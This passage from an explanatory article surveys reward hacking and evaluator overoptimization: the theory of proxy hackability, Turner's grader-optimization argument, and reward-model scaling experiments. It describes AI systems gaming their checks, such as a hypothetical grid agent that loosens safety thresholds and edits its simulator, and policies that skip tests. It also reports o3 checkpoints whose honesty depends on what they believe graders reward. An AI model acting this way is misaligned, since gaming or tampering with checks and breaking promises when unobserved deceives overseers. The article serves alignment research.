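where ε is the tolerated change in the policy, Δ is the size of the largest error, B measures the size of the features that the policy uses to represent answers, and T is the training time. With ε = 0.01 and Δ = B = 1, the guarantee covers patterns rarer than about one in a million up to T = 1. At T = 2 it covers only patterns rarer than one in 24 billion. A longer run doesn't have to go wrong, but the proof soon stops ruling it out.

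A more capable policy can also reach outputs that a weaker one can't, so it can reach more of the evaluator's errors even if the evaluator stays the same. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. A very capable one could reduce the outage count by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still passed. These changes would risk a catastrophic blackout.

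### Optimization that stops short of the highest score

The tilting formula describes the best possible policy under the penalty, but training doesn't always reach it. In the simplest case that Shang and colleagues analyse, the push toward an answer is its probability times its advantage (its score minus the current average score). At the start of the worked example, the push is 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.61), or about 0.20, for correct answers and 0.001 × (0.99 − 0.61), or about 0.0004, for the flawed pattern. Training would therefore make nearly all the answers correct long before the flawed pattern caught up, and Shang and colleagues prove that this kind of stall can last arbitrarily long.

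This is probably the most serious problem for the fourth premise. It means that "moves probability toward whatever scores highest" describes best-of-n and the exact optimum better than the path of a training run. But the stall favours whatever is already common, whether or not it is good. In the example, correct answers happen to start out 600 times as common as the flawed pattern. On a hard problem, the policy might give the flawed pattern 5 percent of the time and a correct answer 0.1 percent of the time, and the stall would then favour the flaw.

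GRPO also weakens this protection, because dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies small gaps. If a group contains 63 correct answers scored 0.95 and one flawed answer scored 0.99, the flawed answer's advantage is √63, or about 7.9. It would be the same if the gap were 0.0004 instead of 0.04. This calculation assumes that the judge returns graded scores. If it returned only "accept" or "reject", a gap of 0.04 would show up only as a slightly higher acceptance rate for flawed answers over many groups.

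### Stopping in time

The conclusion is only that rare errors *can* dominate. The table shows a case where they don't, since a developer who stopped at 0.5 nats would have an excellent policy. Marklund and colleagues prove a general result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, optimizing even a proxy with very little information about the designer's preferences can improve on the best uninformed policy, if the optimization pressure is low enough. In experiments, Gao and colleagues found that gold reward similarly rose and then fell as optimization increased.

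It is hard to know when to stop optimizing, because the judge's scores keep rising after the policy has begun to get worse. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a rule for reward models trained on comparisons, assuming the true rewards follow a normal distribution. Under this rule, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data would raise it by only about 2.3 nats.

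### Why average accuracy is not enough

People usually check an evaluator by measuring its error on a test set. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) showed that a low average error does not guarantee a good optimized policy.

In the worked example, a judge that is completely wrong about the flawed pattern loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, because an average counts each error in proportion to how often that kind of answer appears in the test data. Optimization then changes how often each kind appears. If the judge accepted the flawed pattern at a rate of 0.94 instead of 0.99, its accuracy would still be about 93 percent, but in the limit every answer would be correct. A much cruder judge, with acceptance rates of 0.80 for correct answers, 0.30 for ordinary wrong ones and 0.05 for the flawed pattern, would be only 76 percent accurate.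 But optimizing against it would also give 100 percent correct answers in the limit, so it is safer to optimize hard against than the original judge.

A small enough average error would rule out the problem. The error here is the distance between the judge's acceptance rate and the right verdict, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the average error is below 0.001, a pattern that occurs 0.1 percent of the time can't score as high as correct answers. For patterns a thousand times rarer, the limit is 0.000001, and a test set would need millions of examples to confirm that the judge met it.

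Several theoretical results reach the same conclusion for particular methods. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the error in a policy's expected reward using the reward model's error on its training data and an amplification factor that grows as the policy moves away from that data. In the worked example, the flawed pattern becomes up to 1,000 times as common as at the start. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a bound for best-of-n that grows with the reward model's largest error, not its average error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) adds that optimization can concentrate on the answers whose scores are much too high.

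A high correlation between scores and quality doesn't solve the problem either. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes how a proxy can correlate with the true reward under the starting policy, then lose that correlation during optimization and leave the policy worse than it began. In the worked example, which is an extreme case, the correlation between a kind of answer's acceptance rate and its correctness is 0.998 before training. It is −1 once half of the answers are correct and half have the flawed pattern, because the only wrong answers left are those that score higher than the correct ones.

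Fluri and colleagues measure failure by normalized regret, which is the gap in value between a policy and the best one, divided by the gap between the best and the worst. If value means the share of correct answers, the starting policy in the example has a normalized regret of 0.4 and the fully optimized one has 1. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that a comparison with the best policy can't separate disappointing results from harmful ones. In the example, a regret of 0.3 would be an improvement on the starting policy, while 0.5 would be a loss. They propose comparing a system with what would happen if nobody deployed it. The criticism is fair, but the optimized policy in the example fails under either standard.

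### Why unhackable proxies are nearly trivial

A developer might accept an imperfect evaluator if it could never score a worse policy above a better one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if there are two policies where one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

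Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. If it gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it is unhackable, because it sometimes scores a worse outcome the same as a better one but never ranks it higher.

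This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, on a random half of days, while another cleans only the kitchen, every day. The first has a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.5. The second has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1, so the two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders. Language models also act at random, since they sample their tokens.

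Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy reward can be hacked unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or is indifferent between them. The result assumes that the set of policies contains every small variation on some policy in it (formally, an open set) and that the true reward is not itself indifferent. A proxy that ranks every policy correctly has no harmful errors, and an indifferent one is useless for training.

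The proof is easiest when policies can depend on everything that has happened so far. If the proxy is unhackable, some policy is best by both rewards and another is worst by both. Consider a mixture that follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture covers every level of reward in between. Suppose another policy matches the mixture at λ = 0.6 in true reward, but matches the mixture at λ = 0.4 in proxy reward. The mixture at λ = 0.5 then has a lower true reward than this policy but a higher proxy reward, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy is unhackable, every policy must therefore match the same mixture in both rewards.

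The theorem also applies to policies that are nearly optimal according to the proxy, so limiting the policies to good ones doesn't help. In *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a plain-language summary of the paper, Skalse adds that the theorem covers policies sufficiently close to a given starting policy, so a KL limit alone doesn't solve the problem either.

Finite sets of policies are an exception. Useful unhackable proxies exist for nearly all of them, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the original theorem needs a small extra condition. According to Skalse's summary, this is unlikely to help in practice, because the proof essentially creates the proxy by slightly changing the true reward, so a developer would already have to know the true reward.

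The definition is very strict, since a single pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if training would never find them. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and their example is a robot that might, in principle, solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. A real network also can't adjust the probability of every possible text independently, so the policies it can represent may not include an open set. The theorem shows that developers can't expect an imperfect evaluator to be safe under unlimited optimization, but it doesn't show how often training will go wrong.

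### A slight error with the worst possible result

A small error can also cause severe harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. An agent waits for a long time in a common state, passes through an instrumental goal where it loses 1 point, reaches a terminal goal worth M points, and then returns to the common state. The agent can also choose to stay at the instrumental goal, losing 1 point at every step.

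Suppose M is 100 and leaving the common state takes 1,000 steps on average. An agent that keeps going round earns 99 points every 1,002 steps, or about 0.1 per step. Now suppose the proxy is right everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it gives +5 instead of −1, an error of 6 points on a scale of about 100. The proxy then gives 5 points per step for staying there and still only about 0.1 for going round. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays, although going round is the best behaviour under the true reward, and it earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible.

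The theorem covers any proxy that mixes at least a fixed share of a state's value into its reward, where a state's value means the rewards it leads to later. The optimal policy under the proxy gets −1 if M is large enough and the wait long enough, however small that share is. Marklund and colleagues prove this only for the three-state example. They expect the problem elsewhere when an agent can't often return to high-reward states but can linger in states that merely lead to them.

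A proxy can contain this error even if nobody has been careless. People who compare two short clips of behaviour tend to prefer the one that ends in a promising position, but the standard method for training a reward model treats their choice as a judgment of what happened in the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that when the clips are single steps and raters judge by later rewards in this way, a reward model trained on unlimited data learns each state's value instead of its reward.

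Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes an early experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Human raters compared short clips of play, and the policy trained on the resulting reward model climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

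## Whether a policy has to optimize against its evaluator

The policy that stopped at the top of the ladder learned to climb it because the reward model scored climbing highly. This didn't require any intent to fool the raters, and the policy almost certainly had none. But people often describe such cases as a policy optimizing "against" its evaluator, which suggests an opponent looking for weaknesses.

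"Optimizing against an evaluator" can mean that training selects for high scores, so outputs the evaluator overrates become more common. It can also mean that the trained policy itself aims for high scores and looks for outputs the evaluator will overrate. The main objection to the fourth premise, that optimization moves probability toward whatever scores highest, depends on this difference. If only a policy with that aim could exploit the evaluator, developers could avoid the problem by building policies that aim at something else.

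*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, describes two separate ways a main AI system could come to exploit a helper model that developers use to align it. Training can select for exploitation, or the main system can aim for it. Exploitation is more likely if the helper supplies the main system's training signal, or if the main system has situational awareness, meaning it knows what it is and how people train and test it. A helper that only inspects the main system's internals is less likely to be exploited if the training objective hardly depends on the helper's output.

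### Selection without an aim

Suppose a coding policy works on a hard task, and its evaluator is a set of tests that counts a skipped test as a pass. Honest attempts pass 20 percent of the time. In 2 percent of its attempts, the policy adds a line that makes the testing software skip the difficult test, and these attempts always pass. The average score is about 0.22, so skipping the test scores far above average, and the update makes it more common and honest attempts less common.

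This calculation doesn't depend on why the policy added the line. The policy may have picked up the habit from human programmers, who sometimes skip a broken test for good reasons. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives almost the same example, of a model that always skips difficult tests without ever reasoning about how anyone will score it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) explains reward hacking in general as a result of training that reinforces whatever scores well.

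Best-of-n sampling is an even simpler case, since the selection is done by one line of code that picks the largest score.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, argues that reinforcement learning does not automatically produce an agent that wants reward. A reward changes the policy by strengthening whatever led to it, and the policy may never come to care about the reward itself. The essay calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if the agent reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without the reward. A note added in 2023 limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from its scores without learning a model of the world to plan with. GRPO is one of these methods.

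A policy that skips tests out of habit needn't be a reward optimizer. If the developer announced that skipped tests would now count as failures, a reward optimizer would stop skipping them, but a policy with only the habit would continue until further training removed the habit.

Turner's account therefore leaves the fourth premise standing. If reward strengthens whatever led to it, then a mistaken reward strengthens a mistake.

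### An agent that aims at the score

Turner's main criticism of evaluators, also from 2022, applies instead to designs in which the finished agent is supposed to aim at an evaluator's output. Turner calls this grader-optimization.

Suppose developers want an AI that makes as many diamonds as possible. They build an evaluator that reads a plan and predicts how many diamonds it would produce, then train an agent to find the plan with the highest prediction. Even if this training works perfectly, the agent's goal is to get a high prediction rather than to make diamonds. A plan for a better diamond press might get a prediction of a million diamonds, while a plan containing a strange passage that causes the evaluator to make an error might get a trillion. The agent then has a strong reason to choose the second plan and look for others like it. It can do this without tampering with any hardware,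 because the flaw is in how the evaluator turns plans into numbers. The same problem can arise even when the evaluator is the agent's own idea of what a wise person would think of the plan.

The danger grows with the number of plans searched because of the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the highest of several uncertain estimates to be too high. If all the plans are equally good and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of three plans is overrated by about 0.85 on average, and the best-looking of a million by about 4.9. Choosing between three plans therefore carries little risk, but an agent that searches every plan it can imagine faces much more, particularly if some plans can confuse the evaluator completely, since the errors would then be far larger than a normal distribution would predict.

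An agent that values diamonds also predicts how many diamonds a plan would produce, but it uses the prediction as information about the world. If the agent realizes that a line of thought would only trick its own predictions, it has a reason to abandon that line of thought, because the trick would produce no diamonds. The agent can still make mistakes in its predictions, but it isn't searching for plans that cause them.

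Turner illustrates the difference with a mother who wants her child to take school seriously. She could bring up a child who cares about working hard, or one who cares about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. At first the two children would behave alike. But suppose the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and, without realizing it, gives higher ratings to anything that happens near the gym. As the child who cares about ratings gets better at predicting her, he spends less time on schoolwork and more near the gym. The child who cares about working hard has no reason to do this, even if he notices the same bias.

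According to Turner, values can also survive small errors that would ruin an evaluator. A person obsessed with pink diamonds and a person obsessed with white ones would both make diamonds if they had the power to. By contrast, a single badly overrated plan is enough to mislead an agent that searches all possible plans for the highest score.

The argument also weakens a common reason for trusting evaluators, that grading is easier than writing. This is usually true when the writer is trying to do the task well, but it is much less clear when the writer knows how the grader works and is trying only to get a high grade. Turner was about 95 percent confident that developers would not manage to train an evaluator that was secure against such an agent.

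### How the agent gets its values

Soon after Turner's argument appeared, critics asked how an agent would come to value diamonds in the first place. Developers can't write the value directly into a neural network. In practice they would reward the agent when it seemed to be making diamonds, and that requires an evaluator.

If the developers mistook pictures of diamonds for real ones and rewarded the agent for them, it might learn to value pictures. They might also reward it for thinking about how to make pretty, clear stones, since in training those thoughts did lead to diamonds. Years later, an agent that values pretty, clear stones might cover the planet in quartz. It would be acting on values that contain a mistake the evaluator made during training. It would never have tried to fool an evaluator, and there might no longer be one.

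The critics argue more generally that both designs depend on solving the same problem. To give an agent the right values, developers have to evaluate its behaviour well enough to avoid rewarding the wrong values. But if they could evaluate every plan accurately, no agent could fool their evaluator, and Turner's objection to grader-optimization would no longer apply.

The critic who set out this argument acknowledged that "well enough" is its weak step. A solution that is perhaps 80 percent complete might be enough to teach a value, but an evaluator that has to withstand a deliberate search for its errors might need to be more than 99 percent complete. A teacher who marks one essay in five wrongly can still teach a class to write, but would struggle against a student who studied the marking for its mistakes.

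This is an advantage for Turner's side only if the teacher's errors are mostly random. If the teacher always gives long essays the top mark, the class learns to write long essays, even if no student studies how the teacher marks. Many of the evaluator errors described so far are systematic, such as a judge's tendency to accept an agent's claim that it has finished. Training on such a judge could easily teach a policy to value claims of success.

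One of Turner's defenders suggested that developers might learn to read an agent's reasoning and reinforce only the thoughts in which it pursues diamonds for the right reasons. This would help with plans that are too complicated for anyone to check. But reading the reasoning is also evaluation, and it can go wrong too.

Good values don't fully protect an agent from its own search either. People who sincerely want the truth sometimes talk themselves into bizarre ideologies without anyone trying to deceive them. When a critic raised this, Turner accepted it as some evidence that dangerous lines of thought are more common than the original argument had assumed. An agent with diamond factories would face a milder version of the problem. It could save enormous amounts of energy by letting impurities into the stones, and it would have to decide how impure a stone could be and still count as a diamond.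 Turner's side expects a careful agent to hold back in such cases to avoid drifting away from diamonds. That seems plausible if its idea of a diamond started out sound.

### Simple and static evaluators

Another critic thought that Turner's real target was simple, static evaluators rather than evaluators in general. The argument is most convincing when the evaluator considers only a plan's predicted results, nobody updates it, and the agent can search an enormous range of unusual plans. A better evaluator could also reject a plan for looking suspicious, for example because a plan to make diamonds began with a long message to whoever was grading it. And an evaluator that combined a billion learned patterns could probably lose a few of them and still give much the same grades, so tolerance of small errors isn't unique to values. Turner replied by narrowing the claim to designs in which the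 evaluator's output is the main or only thing the agent optimizes, which excludes a person who compares five plans and picks the one that sounds the most fun.

A frozen judge in a training loop matches this description only in part. It is static, so a stable error in its scoring yields the same reward at every step while the policy changes. But it isn't simple, since a large language model contains a vast number of learned patterns, and a policy in training samples perhaps millions of answers instead of searching every possible plan. In the skipped-tests example, a more complicated evaluator would help only if it detected the skipping.

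### What an aim adds

Even if selection alone can exploit an evaluator, a policy's aims still affect which errors the policy can find and what it does after training ends.

A policy is unlikely to find an evaluator's rare errors by chance, but it may find them by reasoning about the evaluator. If it works out that the evaluator reads only the final summary of a long report, it can write a glowing summary on its first attempt, even if training has never rewarded it for doing so.

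An aim also carries over to new situations. A habit of skipping tests is useless for writing a legal brief, which has no tests. A policy that aims at high scores can try to predict what the new grader will score highly, whether the task is code or law.

Training with an evaluator could produce either kind of policy, and the two might behave identically during training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research describe a way to tell them apart. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour causally depends on what it believes its grader rewards, meaning that it would have behaved differently if it had held different beliefs about the grader. This test is much like the one Kenton and colleagues proposed for agents, but applied to the policy instead of the judge.

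Simply telling a model what its grader likes doesn't work reliably, because the model may be suspicious of what it reads in a prompt. The researchers instead changed its beliefs by training it further on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. They made two copies of each model. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary for-loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

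grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers loops

If the copies used comprehensions 70 percent and 20 percent of the time, the gap would be 50 points. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed the other authority would have a negative gap. Setting the two authorities against each other matters because a model might start using more comprehensions just because it was trained on a lot of text about them, regardless of what anyone rewards.

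The team applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones, while the gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed small, so the model was not just becoming more obedient in general. To check the method, the team also tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This suggests that learning to exploit scores can strengthen a tendency to aim at them, although a similar model based on Kimi K2.5 changed much less.

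In one example, a late version of a model trained for capabilities had to produce a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

That answer looks a lot like preferring reward to a completed task. Turner has become less confident on this point since 2022. Turner originally argued, among other things, that a system would have to start seeking reward early in training, before it knew what reward was, but has withdrawn this argument because language models already know about reward from pretraining, and reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about it from the start. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and would count this prediction as wrong only if a system chose reward over a completed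 task more than 70 percent of the time in varied situations and also tried to influence the reward signal, for instance by rewriting the reward function. The o3 experiments don't meet that standard, since they measured whose preferences the model followed and not whether it tampered with anything. They do show that a policy can become more responsive to its grader during training, which is enough to make an evaluator's errors more dangerous.

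Højmark and colleagues repeated the test with honesty in place of coding style. In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish the task without it. One copy of the model believed that graders rewarded finishing at all costs, and the other that they rewarded honestly admitting failure. The early version of the model behaved similarly under both beliefs. The late version's honesty depended heavily on which belief the researchers had instilled, and a second evaluation, about falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. A model like this might keep its promises while it thinks someone is grading its honesty, then break them once it decides that nobody is. A more accurate evaluator wouldn't fix this, since the model would break its promises when it wasn't being graded.

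## What reward-model experiments show about fixed errors

A clean test of the argument about fixed errors would use an evaluator and a policy that both lack aims, since an aim in either could confuse the result. Early experiments with reward models come close. Few people would say that a frozen reward model wants anything, and it has no prompt that could describe the consequences of a score. Gao and colleagues, who ran the best-known of these experiments, also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. If such a policy gets worse while its scores rise, the explanation has to be the reward model's errors and the optimization that selects for them.

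### Measuring overoptimization

Researchers need a measure of true quality to see a policy get worse, but paying people to rate outputs at every stage of training, for dozens of reward models, would cost too much. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, and treated its score as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, labeling the answer with the higher score as better. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for checking and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

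One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest out of 10 answers. That answer scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model, where 0 is the starting policy's average. Out of 30 answers, the proxy's top choice was a confused sentence about stirring liquid, which scored 0.65 on the proxy and −0.15 on the gold model. Out of 100, the top choice described a tornado and scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model.

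The proxy was the same function throughout. A larger pool of answers simply gave it more chances to pick one that it badly overrated.

Results for a single prompt are noisy, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve. The gold score rises, levels off and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found a simple formula for each method. Both formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence, because it behaves more like a distance than the KL divergence itself, which grows with the square of a small change.

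Best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes how fast the policy improves at first, and β describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement.

For best-of-n, the formula expands to αd − βd². The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where the slope, α − 2βd, is zero, and its maximum is α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is a gain of 1 at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 1,000 gives a gain of 0.95, and the best of 60,000 gives 0.66. Beyond d = 4, or about 24 million answers, the selected answers are worse than an answer drawn at random.

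For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold reward is α − β ln d − β. The reward therefore peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.24, the peak is at d ≈ 4.5, or about 20 nats, with a gain of 1.08. Because the peak's position depends exponentially on α/β, a modest improvement in the proxy can move it a long way. If β falls to 0.20, the peak moves to d ≈ 7.4, or about 55 nats, and the gain rises to 1.48. In the reinforcement learning experiments, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, so the advantage of a larger proxy appeared entirely as a smaller β.

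The team chose the best-of-n formula when it had results only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to data already seen, because researchers can usually find some formula that fits such data. The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure because its slope is infinite at d = 0, which can't be right. However, the alternatives that the team tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

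The two methods also increase KL divergence from the starting policy at very different rates. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A policy at 20 nats after reinforcement learning may therefore have exploited its reward model no more than best-of-n does at 4 nats. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of against KL divergence.

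### Why noise alone would not make quality fall

These curves fall, and ordinary random error can't explain that. If quality and error are independent and both normally distributed, part of every gain in score is real, so harder selection still helps. Gao and colleagues calculate that part as

variance of gold ÷ (variance of gold + variance of noise)

Even if the noise has three times the variance of the gold score, a quarter of each gain is real.

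Other kinds of random error do more damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out how the result depends on the tails of the error. (Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

A simple case shows why the tails of the error distribution matter. Suppose half the answers are good and worth 1, the other half are bad and worth 0, and each answer's score is its worth plus a random error drawn from the same distribution. To score above a threshold t, a good answer needs an error above t − 1, and a bad answer needs an error above t. The share of good answers among those that pass depends on how much more likely an error above t − 1 is than an error above t.

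| Kind of error | t = 1.5 | t = 2 | t = 11 | t = 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 | 99.2% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Exponential, mean 0.5 | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Power law, chance of exceeding x is (0.5/x)³ | 96% | 89% | 57% | 51% |

With normal error, a stricter threshold always increases the share of good answers. With exponential error, the smaller error is always e² times as common as the larger one, so beyond a certain point a stricter threshold doesn't change that share. With power-law error, an answer that scores above 101 almost certainly has a very large error in its favor, and a bad answer is nearly as likely to have one as a good answer. As the threshold rises, the share of good answers therefore increases at first, then falls back toward the original half.

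It never drops below half, though. If the error is independent of quality, a better answer needs a smaller error in its favor to pass a given threshold, so the answers that pass are on average at least as good as the ones the policy started with. The formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted eventually go below zero. If that extrapolation is right, the proxies' errors can't have been independent of quality.

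Heavy tails could still explain a fall from the peak, as in the last row of the table. Kwa and colleagues looked for them by scoring ordinary answers with Starling and 30,000 strings of random tokens with a smaller reward model. Both sets of scores looked roughly normal. But light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and the researchers acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they could test. Still, they think it's more likely that the errors in OpenAI's experiment depended on quality, with high-error answers tending to be bad ones.

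More recent work on heavy tails has mostly had to create them artificially. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) distorted reward scores or attacked a reward model with token strings chosen to score highly. In their theory, going from the best of 100 answers to the best of 10,000 would raise the largest error by a factor of about 1.4 if the tails were like those of a normal distribution, and by a factor of 4 for one of the heavier-tailed families they study.

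#### Errors that go with bad answers

Length is a familiar example of an error that depends on quality. Suppose that in the comparisons used for training, the longer answer was always the better one. A reward model trained on them could learn that longer is better without limit. It would rank the training answers correctly, so training would not correct the error. Optimization would then push the policy toward answers longer than any in the data, where extra length makes them worse. Gao and colleagues expect errors of this kind, which appear outside the range of the training data, to be the main reason that gold scores fell. In other experiments, they had seen optimized policies write very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

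An evaluator can have such an error and still be right on average at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator scores every answer exactly right if its quality is above 1 or below −1. For the mediocre answers in between, it adds normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. An accurate score of 6 requires an answer six standard deviations above the mean, while a mediocre answer can reach 6 with noise of about three standard deviations. Among the answers that score at least 6, the mediocre ones therefore outnumber the excellent ones by more than a million to one. Kwa and colleagues say the average quality of the selected answers approaches 0 as the score threshold rises, though a direct calculation gives 1, the top of the mediocre range. On either figure, stricter selection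 doesn't raise the average into the excellent range.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that as selection gets stricter, the average quality of what it selects can fall without limit. In their construction, the error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of quality, so checking its mean and variance would not reveal a problem. The error differs only in having slightly heavier tails for worse outcomes, which makes extreme overrating more common among them.

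### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy, and the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. They had expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner, since a more capable policy can in principle reach more of an evaluator's errors. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimization, but the gap between proxy and gold scores, which indicates how far a policy has exploited the proxy, was almost the same for both. A second comparison with a much larger proxy gave similar results.

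Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and later experiments, which used language-model judges instead of reward models, gave conflicting results. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that undeserved credit grew at a comparable rate in policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. But in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov found that with one type of judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 training steps and a 4-billion-parameter one after about 320.

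A policy's size is also only a rough measure of its ability to work out what its grader rewards. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may no longer hold once policies can exploit a reward model deliberately.

### How much more data helps

If a reward model's errors come from gaps in its training data, training on more comparisons should reduce them. It did in the 2022 experiments, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The experiments yielded no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data.

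Aouad and colleagues proposed one in 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, then roughly

gain in gold reward ∝ √min(ln M, K)

The K part comes from taking the best of many random draws. If quality is normally distributed, the best of n answers is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. Selecting it takes about ln n nats, so K nats can raise quality by at most √(2K) standard deviations, even with a perfect evaluator.

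The M part has a similar explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The theory assumes that one answer's quality reveals nothing about another's, so the comparisons can at most identify the best of those 2M answers. That answer is about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the mean, and no amount of optimization can reliably find a better one.

With 300,000 comparisons, ln M is about 12.6, so the data limit further improvement beyond roughly that many nats. The theoretical curve then flattens rather than falling, because it describes the best possible use of the data. A real proxy also scores answers unlike any in its data, and the policy can get worse by optimizing for those scores.

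When data are the limit, improving the gain takes far more comparisons. To double the gain, a developer has to double √(ln M), which means quadrupling ln M, or raising M to the fourth power. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. Even for a 10 percent larger gain, a developer with 300,000 comparisons would need about 4.2 million, or 14 times as many.

The fourth power is only a rough guide. If only a share p of the M comparisons is relevant to any one prompt, the number required is p³M⁴. With M = 300,000 and p = 0.001, that is still about 8 trillion. The theory assumes that developers choose all the pairs in advance, so it doesn't cover retraining the reward model in rounds on the policy's latest answers.

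To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score its picks reached. When the labels matched the gold model exactly, a linear function of √(ln M) explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in these highest scores.

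A line in ln M fit almost as well, and for the smallest proxy the two were indistinguishable in the tests. If the gain grew in proportion to ln M itself, doubling it would take M² comparisons instead of M⁴. The fitted lines also include a constant, which the simple calculation leaves out. The gold scores weren't quite normally distributed either, since for each of the four prompts the team examined, they stretched further toward bad answers than toward good ones. The finding that returns diminish steeply is therefore much better supported than the exact exponent.

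In another version of the test, the team drew each label at random, with the better answer more likely, but not certain, to win. This changed about a third of the labels. The peaks still followed nearly the same kind of curve, as one would expect, because random mistakes in individual labels partly cancel out over many comparisons. A consistent mistake, such as always favouring the longer answer, wouldn't cancel out however many comparisons there were.

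### A gold standard that is also a model

In both sets of experiments, the gold standard is itself a reward model with errors. For example, when Gao and colleagues chose the best of 30,000 answers to the riddle about holes and water, the winning answer was that a pothole is a structural weakness that lets water in and damages vehicles. The gold model scored this answer 0.55, higher than the correct answer, "A sponge".

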